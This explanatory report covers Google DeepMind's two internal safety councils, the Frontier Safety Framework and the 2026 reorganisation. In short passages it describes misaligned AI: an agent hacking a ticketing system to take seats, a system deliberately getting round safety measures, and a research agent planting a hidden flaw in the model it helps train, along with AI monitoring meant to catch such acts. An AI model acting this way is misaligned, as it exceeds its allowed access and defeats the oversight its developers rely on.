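# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council

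## The two councils and the company around them

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, has two internal bodies that review its work for risk. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) assesses the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, which set out how the company will develop and use AI. Google first issued the principles in 2018 and revised them in February 2025. The RSC also advises research and product teams on the laboratory's highest-impact work. The AGI Safety Council analyses the extreme risks that very capable AI might pose and recommends safety measures. Google DeepMind describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

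The councils matter to outsiders mainly because of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, Google named both councils among the bodies that approve its response to dangerous capabilities. It did not name either council in the September 2025 and April 2026 versions. It is hard to tell from outside whether the councils lost their approval power or Google only stopped mentioning them, and the answer depends partly on how the company around them works.

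### A laboratory inside Google

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division* (2026). For some years Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed DeepMind separately from Google's main business, under "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact. In February 2023 it announced that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs from that year on because, as Fortune (2023) reported, other Alphabet businesses were adopting the technology.

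Two months later, in April 2023, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told employees in the announcement *Google DeepMind* that DeepMind would merge with the Brain team, an AI group within Google Research. Pichai, who is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, made Hassabis chief executive of the new unit and gave it the job of developing the general AI systems that would power Google's next products. The laboratory has since been a unit of Google, with Google's managers above it and Alphabet above them. Any authority the two councils have presumably comes from that management, but this is an inference from the company's structure, because no founding document for either council has come to light.

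In 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams of Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In late August 2026, the press reported that about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI would leave Google DeepMind for Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation. The team's duties include testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the original Wall Street Journal report. Some members feared for their independence. Google replied that bringing its responsibility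 teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models.

Helen King heads the departing team, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT that cites the business outlet Quartz. Google DeepMind listed King as one of the RSC's two co-chairs as recently as March 2026. If she moved with her team and kept her seat, a co-chair of the laboratory's own review council now works outside the laboratory, in the division that Kent Walker runs as president of global affairs for Google and Alphabet. She may equally have given up the seat. The reports of the transfer were published in the days before it was due, and no later public statement about her role on the council is known.

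### Who runs it

Nobody at Google DeepMind currently has the title of chief executive. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu is now senior vice president of Google DeepMind, remains Google's chief AI architect, and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's developer tools. He is therefore responsible for both the laboratory that houses the councils and a large consumer product.

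In late August, Google's *Featured authors* page, which gives the titles of the company's senior people, listed Kavukcuoglu as senior vice president and Hassabis as chair. The arrangement was still in place at the end of November 2026, when Kavukcuoglu gave an interview to the Financial Times as head of the laboratory. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* summarises the interview. Press headlines accurately reported the departure of a chief executive, but they can leave the impression that another one took over.

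Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Bonk (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* that the laboratory had no separate chair before. The word "chair" suggests a board, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned one when announcing the change. Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders. By that description, he has influence over the laboratory but no direct authority within it.

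Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change alongside model delays and several prominent departures. Jeff Dean, whom Pichai had made Google's chief scientist in the 2023 merger, left at the same time to start an independent company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat.

In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis did not mention either council or the executives who lead them. Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, was still Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist in mid-September, when Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported on the institute, a new platform for essays about AGI. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, and Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, adds that Hassabis is its chair. The institute publishes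 and debates, but its announced purpose does not include reviewing models. It is relevant here only because Legg has a leading role in both the institute and the AGI Safety Council.

### The bodies and their tasks

Google DeepMind describes the councils most clearly on its web page *Responsibility & Safety*, which names Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and King as co-chairs of the RSC, and Legg as leader of the AGI Safety Council. A report that Google published in February 2026 names two more bodies, the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council. The Framework also mentions a "governance function", which Google has not linked to any named group.

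| Body | Level | Members named in public | Stated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Google DeepMind | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chairs as of March 2026 | Assesses research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles; advises research and product teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, leader | Analyses extreme risks from AGI; recommends safety measures |
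| Governance function | Not specified | None | Accepts or rejects a safety case under the Framework, since version 3.0 |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | None known | Approves model releases, according to Google's report of February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google and Alphabet | Described as Google senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises Alphabet's board and management on AGI |
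| Alphabet's board of directors | Alphabet | All directors | Oversees the management of the whole company |
| AI responsibility team | Google DeepMind until the move due in September 2026, then Google global affairs | Helen King, head, according to Darth Sahara | Tests models for severe risks; studies how people interact with chatbots |

*2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises what the laboratory told the British government in October 2023. It mentions a "Responsible AI Council" that provides oversight at the laboratory. A machine wrote the summary and no editor had yet reviewed it, so the phrase could be an earlier name for the RSC, the name of a different group, or a mistake. The entry is too weak as evidence to count the council as a separate body.

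The table does not show who can overrule whom. The company describes both councils with verbs such as "evaluate", "advise", "analyse" and "recommend". It uses "approve" for the Launch Review forum and, in version 2.0 of the Framework, for a group of bodies that included the councils.

### The Framework, through one example

A new Gemini model could be much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Google has defined in advance a critical capability level (CCL) for cyberattacks, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Google would have no time to prepare if it only found out once a model had reached the CCL, so it sets a lower alert threshold and tests its models against it.

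When the model crosses the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. For a model skilled at hacking, the plan might include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block requests for help with an attack. If the model reaches the CCL, Google has to write a safety case. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks technology companies' published policies, describes this as an assessable argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, which an appropriate corporate governance body must approve before general release. The Framework has used the term "governance function" for that body since version 3.0.

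The early steps of the example have already happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a reading of Google's document describing the model and its tests. By the Framework's logic, that called for a response plan but not yet a safety case.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the tracked capability level (TCL), for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the TCL, which applies only in certain domains, in an update to its post on version 3.0. The Framework's stated aim is still to address severe risks. In *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the text of version 3.1, Google DeepMind presents the Framework as a complement to its wider responsibility practices and a way to keep its innovation consistent with the AI Principles. The RSC ordinarily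 reviews projects against those principles, so its work is much broader than the Framework, and a project can raise an ethical question for the RSC without coming near a CCL.

### What evidence there is

Most of what outsiders know about the councils comes from the company's own web pages, and their wording varies. In an April 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) described the AGI Safety Council as a body that analyses AGI risk and best practices and makes recommendations. In December 2025, announcing a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the RSC works across teams to monitor emerging risk and review ethics and safety assessments. On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, the company describes the RSC's job as evaluating research and projects against the AI Principles. The two descriptions of the RSC are compatible. They may differ because its remit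 widened or only because different people wrote them, and no public source shows which explanation is right.

The texts of the Framework are better evidence because they are dated and numbered. Google DeepMind lists all four versions: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Comparing them shows when the councils' names were removed. The texts contain the company's stated rules for itself, which it can rewrite, but they don't describe any particular meeting or decision. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin, and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

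Google also publishes its test results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. These documents are the closest thing to a case file. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card shows that the model crossed a threshold, but test results cannot show who then discussed the result or whether any of them objected.

In 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an *AGI Safety Manager* in its Responsible Development and Innovation team to "manage the operation of our AGI Safety Council", a role its more polished pages don't mention. The advertisement is decent evidence that the council had, or was about to have, staff support and regular business, but it is two years old and describes the post as the company planned it.

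Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that human oversight would remain essential as AI systems become more complex. Legg told the same newspaper that a call by the head of Anthropic, a rival developer, to slow the release of new models was "worth considering". These remarks show the leaders' views but don't describe how the councils work.

Press reports can reveal what the company has not published, but fewer of them are independent than the number of articles suggests. The Wall Street Journal based its account of the August 2026 transfer on an internal email and message-board discussions. Blueprint for Free Speech relays that account, and Darth Sahara relays Quartz's, so agreement among these reports adds little confirmation. The Journal's reporting was also about a team and contains little information about how either council works.

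Neither council appears to publish minutes, a charter or a full list of its members. Google DeepMind's page introducing the councils includes none of these, and none is known to be public elsewhere, though one could have gone unnoticed in a regulatory filing or evidence submitted to a parliament. On that page, Google DeepMind names only Ibrahim, King and Legg in connection with the councils and does not state how many other members there are.

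## The Responsibility and Safety Council

Google DeepMind gave its fullest public account of the RSC in October 2023, in a letter to the British government. Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and its technology minister had asked the laboratory to describe its practices in seven areas. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* calls the RSC a "dedicated internal governance body" that helps to uphold the AI Principles. Its members, a rotating group of the laboratory's senior leaders, had held regular review meetings for more than five years. They recommended whether a model should go ahead and on what conditions.

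The full letter also describes the "Responsible AI Council", which the AGORA database's machine-written summary left unclear. Google set up this council, which included senior executives, to assess novel and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. It is a separate body at the parent company, not the RSC under an earlier name. In 2023, both councils could presumably have reviewed a difficult model.

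### Where the council came from

Five years before the letter was 2018, so the first meetings took place that year or earlier. DeepMind was then still separate from Google's main business. Google issued its AI Principles in 2018. Lila Ibrahim, now one of the RSC's co-chairs, became DeepMind's first chief operating officer the same year, according to The Next Web's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). The three events may be connected, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have published the council's founding date or a reason for creating it.

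Before the 2023 merger with Google's Brain team, the company used other names for its internal review. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that DeepMind helped to found, described the DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel on an old version of its website as part of a cross-functional group of staff who met to review research proposals and assess their possible effects. In May 2022, DeepMind (2022) wrote of a "multidisciplinary leadership group" that advised on risks. The company also used the name Institutional Review Committee around that time. In June 2023, two months after the merger, The Next Web reported on an "internal review committee" that met regularly. The letter that used the name Responsibility and Safety Council followed four months later.

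These descriptions most likely refer to one body that changed its name. The Next Web based its article on an interview with Ibrahim and gave the review committee as an example of how the laboratory guides the release of its research. If a separate RSC had already been meeting for five years, it would be odd for the article to describe another committee with nearly the same job and leave out the RSC.

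The accounts of the membership are harder to reconcile. The Next Web listed machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy professionals, whereas the company told the British government that senior leaders sat on the council. Both descriptions could apply to the same people, since the company also wrote that it designed the council to represent different teams and functions. But as far as is known, the company has not publicly stated that the Institutional Review Committee became the RSC. If the RSC was new in 2023, a predecessor would have held some of the meetings in the five years the letter mentions.

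The committee's work changed more clearly than its name did. Graepel's group reviewed research proposals, and the Partnership on AI mentioned his experience with ethical publication practices, so the group probably most often considered whether and how to publish research. In June 2023 the committee was discussing ways to spread the technology's benefits, changes to research areas, and which projects needed outside advice. By October the company was describing recommendations on whether to develop or deploy a model. The laboratory's models now run inside Google's products, including the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis. A review process that developed around research papers therefore has to handle commercial releases, where delays cost much more.

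### Who sits on it

Before joining DeepMind, Ibrahim worked at the chipmaker Intel, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and the online education company Coursera. According to TIME's *Lila Ibrahim*, she spent more than 50 hours in interviews for the job in 2017, partly to satisfy herself that DeepMind was the right place to work on such a powerful technology. As chief operating officer, she has overseen the laboratory's operations and growth and led its work on responsibility and governance.

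Her co-chair, Helen King, is vice-president for responsibility. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which was online in July 2026, describes King as the person who sets the laboratory's strategy for responsible AI. If she did so while co-chairing the council, she helped lead the review as well as the strategy behind it.

Neither woman's seat is certain beyond March 2026, the date of the latest known copy of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. King may have left the council if she moved to global affairs with her team. Ibrahim's absence from the August messages about the new leadership is weak evidence that she has left, since Hassabis named only Koray Kavukcuoglu and a colleague called Josh among the laboratory's leaders and referred to everyone else as the rest of the executive team. There is no known report of her leaving, and it is safest to assume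 she is still in post.

Google DeepMind has not disclosed how long the other, unnamed members serve or who selects them, though someone in senior management presumably makes the selection.

Rotation lets leaders from many parts of the laboratory learn how a review works and take that knowledge back to their teams, and it prevents a small group from becoming permanent gatekeepers. But because members serve for less time, they build up less knowledge of earlier cases unless permanent staff keep a record for them. Members also run their own teams, so the council could review a member's own project. Google DeepMind has not published a rule on whether that member must step aside.

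As Google DeepMind describes the council, all its members work for the company. Outside experts advise on particular topics, such as biosecurity, bias or persuasion, but do not appear to have seats. They have influenced at least one major release, AlphaFold's protein-structure predictions.

### How a project goes through review

In the process Google DeepMind set out in 2023, the Responsible Development and Innovation team is the first to review a proposal to train a new language model or update an existing one. The team is permanent and works with researchers across the laboratory. It tries to determine whether the model poses ethical or safety risks, and makes sure the developers build in suitable protections.

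The team carries out a formal assessment only if a model "may pose risks", and the council draws on that assessment, so a project that the team judges harmless may never reach the council. Google DeepMind has not published the criteria for this first judgment. Its web page says the council advises on the laboratory's "highest impact work", which suggests that members see only a selection of projects. A laboratory with thousands of projects could hardly send them all to the council, but the selection gives the permanent staff considerable influence over what their seniors discuss.

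When a model may pose risks, the Responsible Development and Innovation team and the model's developers fill in a standard document, the Ethics and Safety Assessment. In it they describe the model's specific risks and benefits, how each might come about, and how they plan to address the risks. They update the document at various stages of development. The developers know the model best and can act on a problem as soon as somebody identifies it, but they also want the project to succeed, and they help write the account that the council will read. How much this biases the assessment depends on how freely the team can disagree with them in writing, and the company has not described what happens when the two groups disagree.

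Researchers in ethics and safety may do studies to support the assessment, and the team may consult outside specialists, for instance about risks that have already appeared in similar models from other companies. The leading models also go through tests. In 2023 the tests for language models already on the market covered harmful content, fairness and inclusion. The laboratory was still developing tests for more dangerous abilities in four areas: biological security, persuasion and manipulation, cyberattacks, and models copying themselves and adapting without human help. The company has since built up such tests under the Framework, so a council member today should have much more evidence about extreme risks than a member in 2023. It is unclear whether the council receives the full results or only a summary.

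At the meeting, members use the assessment and test results to make recommendations. According to the company, they may recommend whether to continue developing or deploying the model, safety and ethics conditions for continuing the project, or both. The company did not give examples of conditions, but they might include filtering certain requests or releasing the model to fewer users.

The company says that developers work with colleagues elsewhere in the laboratory on protections for the model while the council meets. This saves time and lets members comment on the protections while the developers can still change them easily. It also means that a project already has momentum, staff and perhaps a planned release date by the time the council discusses its merits.

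The council sometimes prompts new protections. Google DeepMind gives the example of SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated material so that software can later recognise it. The company wrote that the RSC can act as a "catalyst" for such work, but did not explain the members' role in SynthID. The example suggests that reviewers may ask for safeguards that do not yet exist, which is a more useful power than choosing from a standard list.

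The steps that follow a recommendation are the least documented. The letter does not name the person who receives the recommendation, and it contains no procedure for a team that wants to appeal or a leader who wants to overrule the council. The company also does not explain who later checks that a team has met its conditions. The repeated updates to the assessment would be a natural time for that check, but this is a guess.

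After a favourable recommendation from the RSC, a model still faced other reviews before it went into a Google product. In 2023 a central team at Google carried out ethical reviews of new AI technologies before launch, with help from experts in fairness, security, privacy and human rights. Google also ran a similar risk assessment process for applications that use Google DeepMind's models. Later reviewers could in theory correct a weak recommendation from the RSC, but reviewers at each stage may also be less careful if they know that others will look at the same model.

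Internal review can control little of what users do with a model after its release. According to The Next Web, citing a Guardian article, King has compared the job to making a knife, whose maker cannot control how it is later used. The comparison fits models that people can download better than models that Google runs on its own computers, where it can monitor for misuse and withdraw access.

Parts of this process were probably still in place two years after the letter. The ethics and safety assessments that the RSC was reviewing in December 2025 match the document that the Responsible Development and Innovation team prepared in 2023. The AGI Safety Council's manager was to work in the same team, so the team's staff may do preparatory work for both councils.

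The reorganisation of August 2026 has made the present arrangement less clear, because published reports call the departing group the AI responsibility team and none explains whether it includes Responsible Development and Innovation. If it does, the people who prepare the council's files now work in a different division from the developers whose models they assess. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, members of the departing team feared they would have less access to the Gemini developers' work and therefore more trouble asking the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, and managers refused. If Google was right in 2024 to want its responsibility teams near the people who build the models, a review based on files from the global affairs division will be worse.

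### The text it applies

The council judges projects against Google's AI Principles, so it can be only as strict as they allow. The 2018 version had two parts. The first listed seven objectives: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the principles. The second listed four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI.

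In February 2025 Google replaced the whole text, on the same day that it published version 2.0 of the Framework. The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google dropped the list of four areas but kept some of its content in a softer form.

| Subject | AI Principles of 2018 | AI Principles since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
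| Weapons | No technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | No surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Human oversight and due diligence to keep work in line with widely accepted principles |
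| Harm weighed against benefit | Where there is a material risk of harm, proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and add safety constraints | Develop and deploy where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Unfair bias | Avoid creating or reinforcing it | Use design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to avoid it |

Suppose an army asks for software that helps a drone choose its targets. Under the 2018 text, a council member could ask whether the software's principal purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them. If it was, the project was ruled out, whatever its benefits. Under the present text, the member has to argue that the software's benefits do not substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks, or that it conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law. The council might still turn the project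 down, but the objection is harder to make, because international law permits many weapons and the army would have many benefits to cite.

The earlier list was never as firm as its critics sometimes remember. The words "principal purpose" left room for military work such as logistics, and the rule on surveillance depended on norms that governments dispute. The first of the four bans, on technology likely to cause overall harm, already included the weighing of benefits against risks that is now the main test. Google also had a serious case for the change. Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced it, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including in support of national security. Someone who accepts that argument will regard a flat ban on weapons as a mistake. Even so, the revision removed the only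 part of the text that allowed a reviewer to say no without weighing benefits against risks, which reduces a review council's power whatever one thinks of defence work.

The change probably matters little for most of what the RSC reviews. A new language model is not designed as a weapon or a surveillance system, and reviewers already had to weigh its risks against its benefits under the old text. The change affects a smaller number of projects and collaborations, many of them with governments.

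DeepMind also had its own rules. In June 2023 The Next Web reported that the laboratory's Operating Principles ruled out some work, such as autonomous weapons. By October the company was describing the RSC's task as upholding the AI Principles, which Google writes and can change. There is no known public statement on whether the Operating Principles remain in force. If they do, the council may still have a ban on autonomous weapons to apply. If they lapsed after the merger, the laboratory lost control of its reviewers' standard about two years before Google relaxed the AI Principles.

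### Whether it can refuse

The company has described the council's role in several ways. In 2022, DeepMind wrote that its leadership group "advises". In 2023, it described the RSC as making "recommendations" about whether to proceed. In September 2024, a company manager presented slides in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024) that described how the RSC "evaluates" research, projects and collaborations. The current web page also uses "evaluates" and adds that the council is "advising and partnering with" research and product teams.

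None of these words rules out a power to refuse. A council that evaluates a project against a standard can find that the project fails, and a recommendation not to proceed is in effect a refusal if the company always follows it. Because the chief operating officer co-chairs the council, a team leader would find it hard to ignore its recommendations. In many companies, a senior committee gets its way without formal authority because nobody wants to be blamed for overriding it if something goes wrong.

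"Partnering" is harder to reconcile with a veto. Partners share an aim, here presumably to release the project in an acceptable form. A council with that aim will tend to ask what would make a model safe enough to release, and will seldom ask whether the laboratory should build it at all. There is good reason to work this way, since researchers bring problems early to people they expect to help and hide them from people they expect to stop the work. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether such a council rarely needs to refuse a project or is unable to.

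The RSC's old name, Institutional Review Committee, resembles that of the institutional review boards that review medical and psychological research on people in the United States. Under federal rules, such a board may approve a study, require changes to it or disapprove it. Officials of the university or hospital may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has turned down, which protects a refusal from people who would benefit from overriding it. Google DeepMind has published no comparable rule for the RSC, and the word "recommendations" suggests that somebody else makes the decision.

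The company used stronger language elsewhere in the same letter. It was exploring a scheme that would sort models into risk categories before training and attach protections to each category. A team that wanted to relax the protections could submit its model to an "expert committee", which would review the evidence and itself adjust the category. The scheme was only an idea at the time, and Google DeepMind did not identify this committee with the RSC. But the contrast suggests that the company chose not to describe the RSC as a decision-making body.

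In February 2025, Google reported more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, and certificates for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI (Google, 2025). Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a working system for managing AI risks, but neither the certificates nor the paper count shows whether a project has ever stopped because the RSC advised against it.

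Judging by the wording alone, the council most likely advises, and the head of the laboratory, or someone he has delegated to, makes the final decision. The head was Hassabis until August 2026 and would now be Kavukcuoglu.

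## The AGI Safety Council

The earliest known public mention of the AGI Safety Council is the 2024 advertisement for a manager to run it. The RSC had by then been meeting for more than five years. Applications were due by 6 May. One job site's copy from early May is labelled "15 days ago", so Google DeepMind probably published the advertisement in the second half of April.

The council probably started between late 2023 and April 2024. The company did not mention an AGI Safety Council in its October 2023 letter to the British government, which AGORA reproduces, even though the government was about to host a summit on extreme risks and a council for them would have been an obvious thing to mention. In the advertisement, the company sought a "first operational hire" to help define how the committee worked, which also suggests that it was new.

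Senior researchers may also have been meeting for longer, without staff or a formal name. The letter mentions a cross-functional team that was working out how to manage the risks of future models, and some of its members may have later joined the council, helped draft the Framework, or both. Google published version 1.0 of the Framework on 17 May 2024, eleven days after applications closed.

### Its leader and its unnamed members

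Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and was one of the first people to use the term AGI, leads the council. Google DeepMind (2024) named him as its leader in slides from that September and still did so on its web page in March 2026.

The company has not named any other member. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) names both RSC co-chairs but only Legg from the AGI Safety Council. Legg wrote that post with Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and Four Flynn, who would be natural members given the subject. So would Tom Lue, who discussed version 2.0 of the Framework as the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework*. No known source places any of the four on the council.

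Even less is public about this council than about the RSC. Google DeepMind has not disclosed the AGI Safety Council's size, how often it meets, or whether its members rotate as the RSC's do.

### The risks it covers

In the April 2025 post, Google DeepMind described the council's task in general terms, as analysing AGI risk and recommending safety measures. In the advertisement, it wrote that the council deals with extreme risk from AGI, "whether from misalignment, misuse, or structural risks".

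Misuse means a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example to break into a power company's computers. Misalignment means the system itself pursues a goal that people did not intend. The April 2025 post gives the example of an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already have. In the extreme version, a system recognises that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately gets round the safety measures. Structural risks come from interactions between many companies, governments and AI systems, which can cause serious harm even if nobody intended it and no single system malfunctioned.

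In the 2025 paper that the post introduced, Google DeepMind added accidents as a fourth area but concentrated on misuse and misalignment. The council may also cover accidents, or the company may regard them as an ordinary engineering problem.

The definition of AGI has become more demanding. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues required AGI only to match humans at most cognitive tasks, whereas the definition that Constantin reports from the company's new institute covers all the capabilities of the human brain. The change probably makes little practical difference to the council, because the manager's job was to assess "AGI related efforts and technologies", which would include current research toward AGI.

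### How the council is run

The manager was to join Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team. The manager's main tasks for the council were to manage its operation, write analyses and reports for it, and lead "AGI safety reviews of relevant projects" with the teams running those projects.

The manager would also work inside the Gemini safety, frontier safety and governance, and scalable alignment teams. Scalable alignment is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check. The manager could learn about a worrying result from the researchers who found it, well before it appeared in a formal report. The manager would also take the council's guidance back to the researchers and help them put it into practice.

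The arrangement depended heavily on the manager. Council members with full-time jobs elsewhere would have seen many projects mainly through the manager's reports, which the manager would have written after working closely with the people under review. The RSC's assessments have the same weakness. The AGI Safety Council had at least one protection, because Legg and presumably some of his colleagues know the research well enough to notice omissions in a report.

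The company's list of qualifications suggests that the council had few settled procedures and that its manager would have had to rely on persuasion. The company wanted someone comfortable with ambiguity who enjoyed finding "good enough" answers to open-ended problems. Experience of governance processes was an advantage but not a requirement. On the application form, the company asked candidates about their experience in AGI safety and in handling senior colleagues, AI governance or processes.

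It is unknown whether anyone got the job. One recruitment site removed the listing in November 2024, possibly because the company had filled the post or because the listing was old.

The same team also had staff for the RSC. In a similar advertisement, Google DeepMind sought an AI Ethics & Safety Manager to review the safety performance of models and advise the RSC, among others. An advertisement for an Emerging Impacts Manager, online in June 2026, describes a similar role advising the RSC. If one team prepares the work of both councils, its staff can pass a project from one to the other and avoid asking developers the same questions twice. However, a single mistake by the team, such as wrongly judging early on that a project is harmless, can mislead both councils.

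### Dividing the work with the RSC

The RSC reviews projects of every kind, while the AGI Safety Council considers one class of danger in any project that raises it. A new weather-forecasting model would concern only the RSC, if it went to a council at all. Google DeepMind has not published a standard for the AGI Safety Council comparable to the AI Principles.

The division is less clear in the April 2025 post, where Dragan and colleagues wrote that the councils work closely together to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. This wording suggests that the AGI Safety Council takes part in the RSC's own reviews when the subject is AGI. The company has not explained whether the council is a group of specialists who advise the RSC or an equal partner with its own right to object.

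On its web page, Google DeepMind describes the risks that the AGI Safety Council handles as ones that could arise "in the future". It used the same words in September 2024, and some of those risks have since come much closer. According to Constantin, when Legg and his fellow directors launched their institute in September 2026, they named cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns and used the word "future" only for the loss of control over self-improving systems. The council's remit almost certainly includes hacking, which models have become good at, although the web page's wording would literally exclude it. In version 2.0 of the Framework, Google gave the council a part in responding to the capabilities of its present models.

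Both councils could be responsible for a project such as an AI research agent that proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and uses the results to improve the next Gemini model. Such a project is realistic, since in August 2026 a DeepMind executive linked the industry's spending on AI to self-improving machines.

After the usual Ethics and Safety Assessment, the RSC would weigh the agent's likely benefits, such as faster medical research, against its foreseeable risks. Members might ask what happens to junior researchers' jobs, whether customers' private data could enter the experiments, and who should have access. They could recommend releasing the agent to a small group of approved users.

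The AGI Safety Council would start with worse outcomes. It would ask whether the agent could put a hidden flaw into the model it was helping to train, how quickly a rival that stole it could overtake the laboratory, and whether other companies would cut their safety testing to keep up. It might then recommend the kind of monitoring that Dragan and colleagues describe, in which a second AI system watches the agent and, when unsure about an action, blocks it or refers it for further review.

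The two councils could easily disagree about when a model becomes dangerous. Much of the RSC's documented work concerns whether to develop or deploy a model, and most products pose their main risks once customers use them. A research agent might be most dangerous before release, while it works on the next model with access to the laboratory's computers. In October 2023, the company listed restrictions on internal use among the protections that future models might need. Either council could recommend such restrictions, but no known public rule requires either to review a powerful model before staff start using it internally.

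If the RSC recommended a limited release and the AGI Safety Council wanted the work to stop, the head of the laboratory would presumably have to choose. More likely, the two councils would reach an agreement first, because they share staff and the people involved are senior.

### Recommending and approving

The company usually describes the council as a body that makes recommendations, but in version 2.0 of the Framework, Google listed it among the bodies that give approval.

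A change over time does not explain the difference. Google published version 2.0 of the Framework in February 2025, and the current description of the council was already on Google DeepMind's web page that month. Two months later, Legg co-wrote the post that describes his council as making recommendations. The post also discusses the Framework, including its new section on misalignment, but does not mention any approval role for the council.

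The most likely explanation is that approving a response plan means judging whether its safety measures are good enough, which is close to what a council that recommends such measures does anyway. Somebody else could still decide whether and when to release the model, although the council could delay the release by refusing to approve the plan. That power would be real but narrow, and the company might well leave it out of a one-sentence description of the council's everyday work.

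Google may also have used "approve" loosely. Committees in large companies often approve papers that a chief executive can then overrule, and if the council worked this way, its role was advisory. Alternatively, any one of the listed bodies may have been able to approve a plan. Google could then have sent plans to the other bodies, and the AGI Safety Council might have approved very few or none.

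The advertisement doesn't make clear whether the council makes decisions or only advises. According to the advertisement, the manager's reports were to "inform decision making", which could mean the council's own decisions or those of the managers it advises. Google has not disclosed the crucial fact, which is whether a manager could adopt a response plan that the council had rejected.

### Legg on the pace of AI

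Legg leads the council, and his public statements are the best available guide to his concerns, though he was speaking for himself. In April 2025 he told Axios that AGI would be a very powerful technology that "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). He called the laboratory's safety paper a starting point for discussion and said it had no simple recipe for making AGI safe.

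Legg spoke more directly about pace in September 2026, in the Financial Times interview that accompanied the institute's launch. He said AI was advancing very fast and its capabilities must not get ahead of safety controls. Four days earlier, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for slower releases, though not a pause. Legg thought the call worth considering and, according to the Singapore news service CNA, found it "interesting directionally". According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he added that the parties still had to discuss seriously how a slowdown would work.

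Legg expressed sympathy for the proposal but left the hard part unresolved. Neither CNA nor 凤凰网 reports that he promised Google would delay a model or said what the AGI Safety Council thought of the idea.

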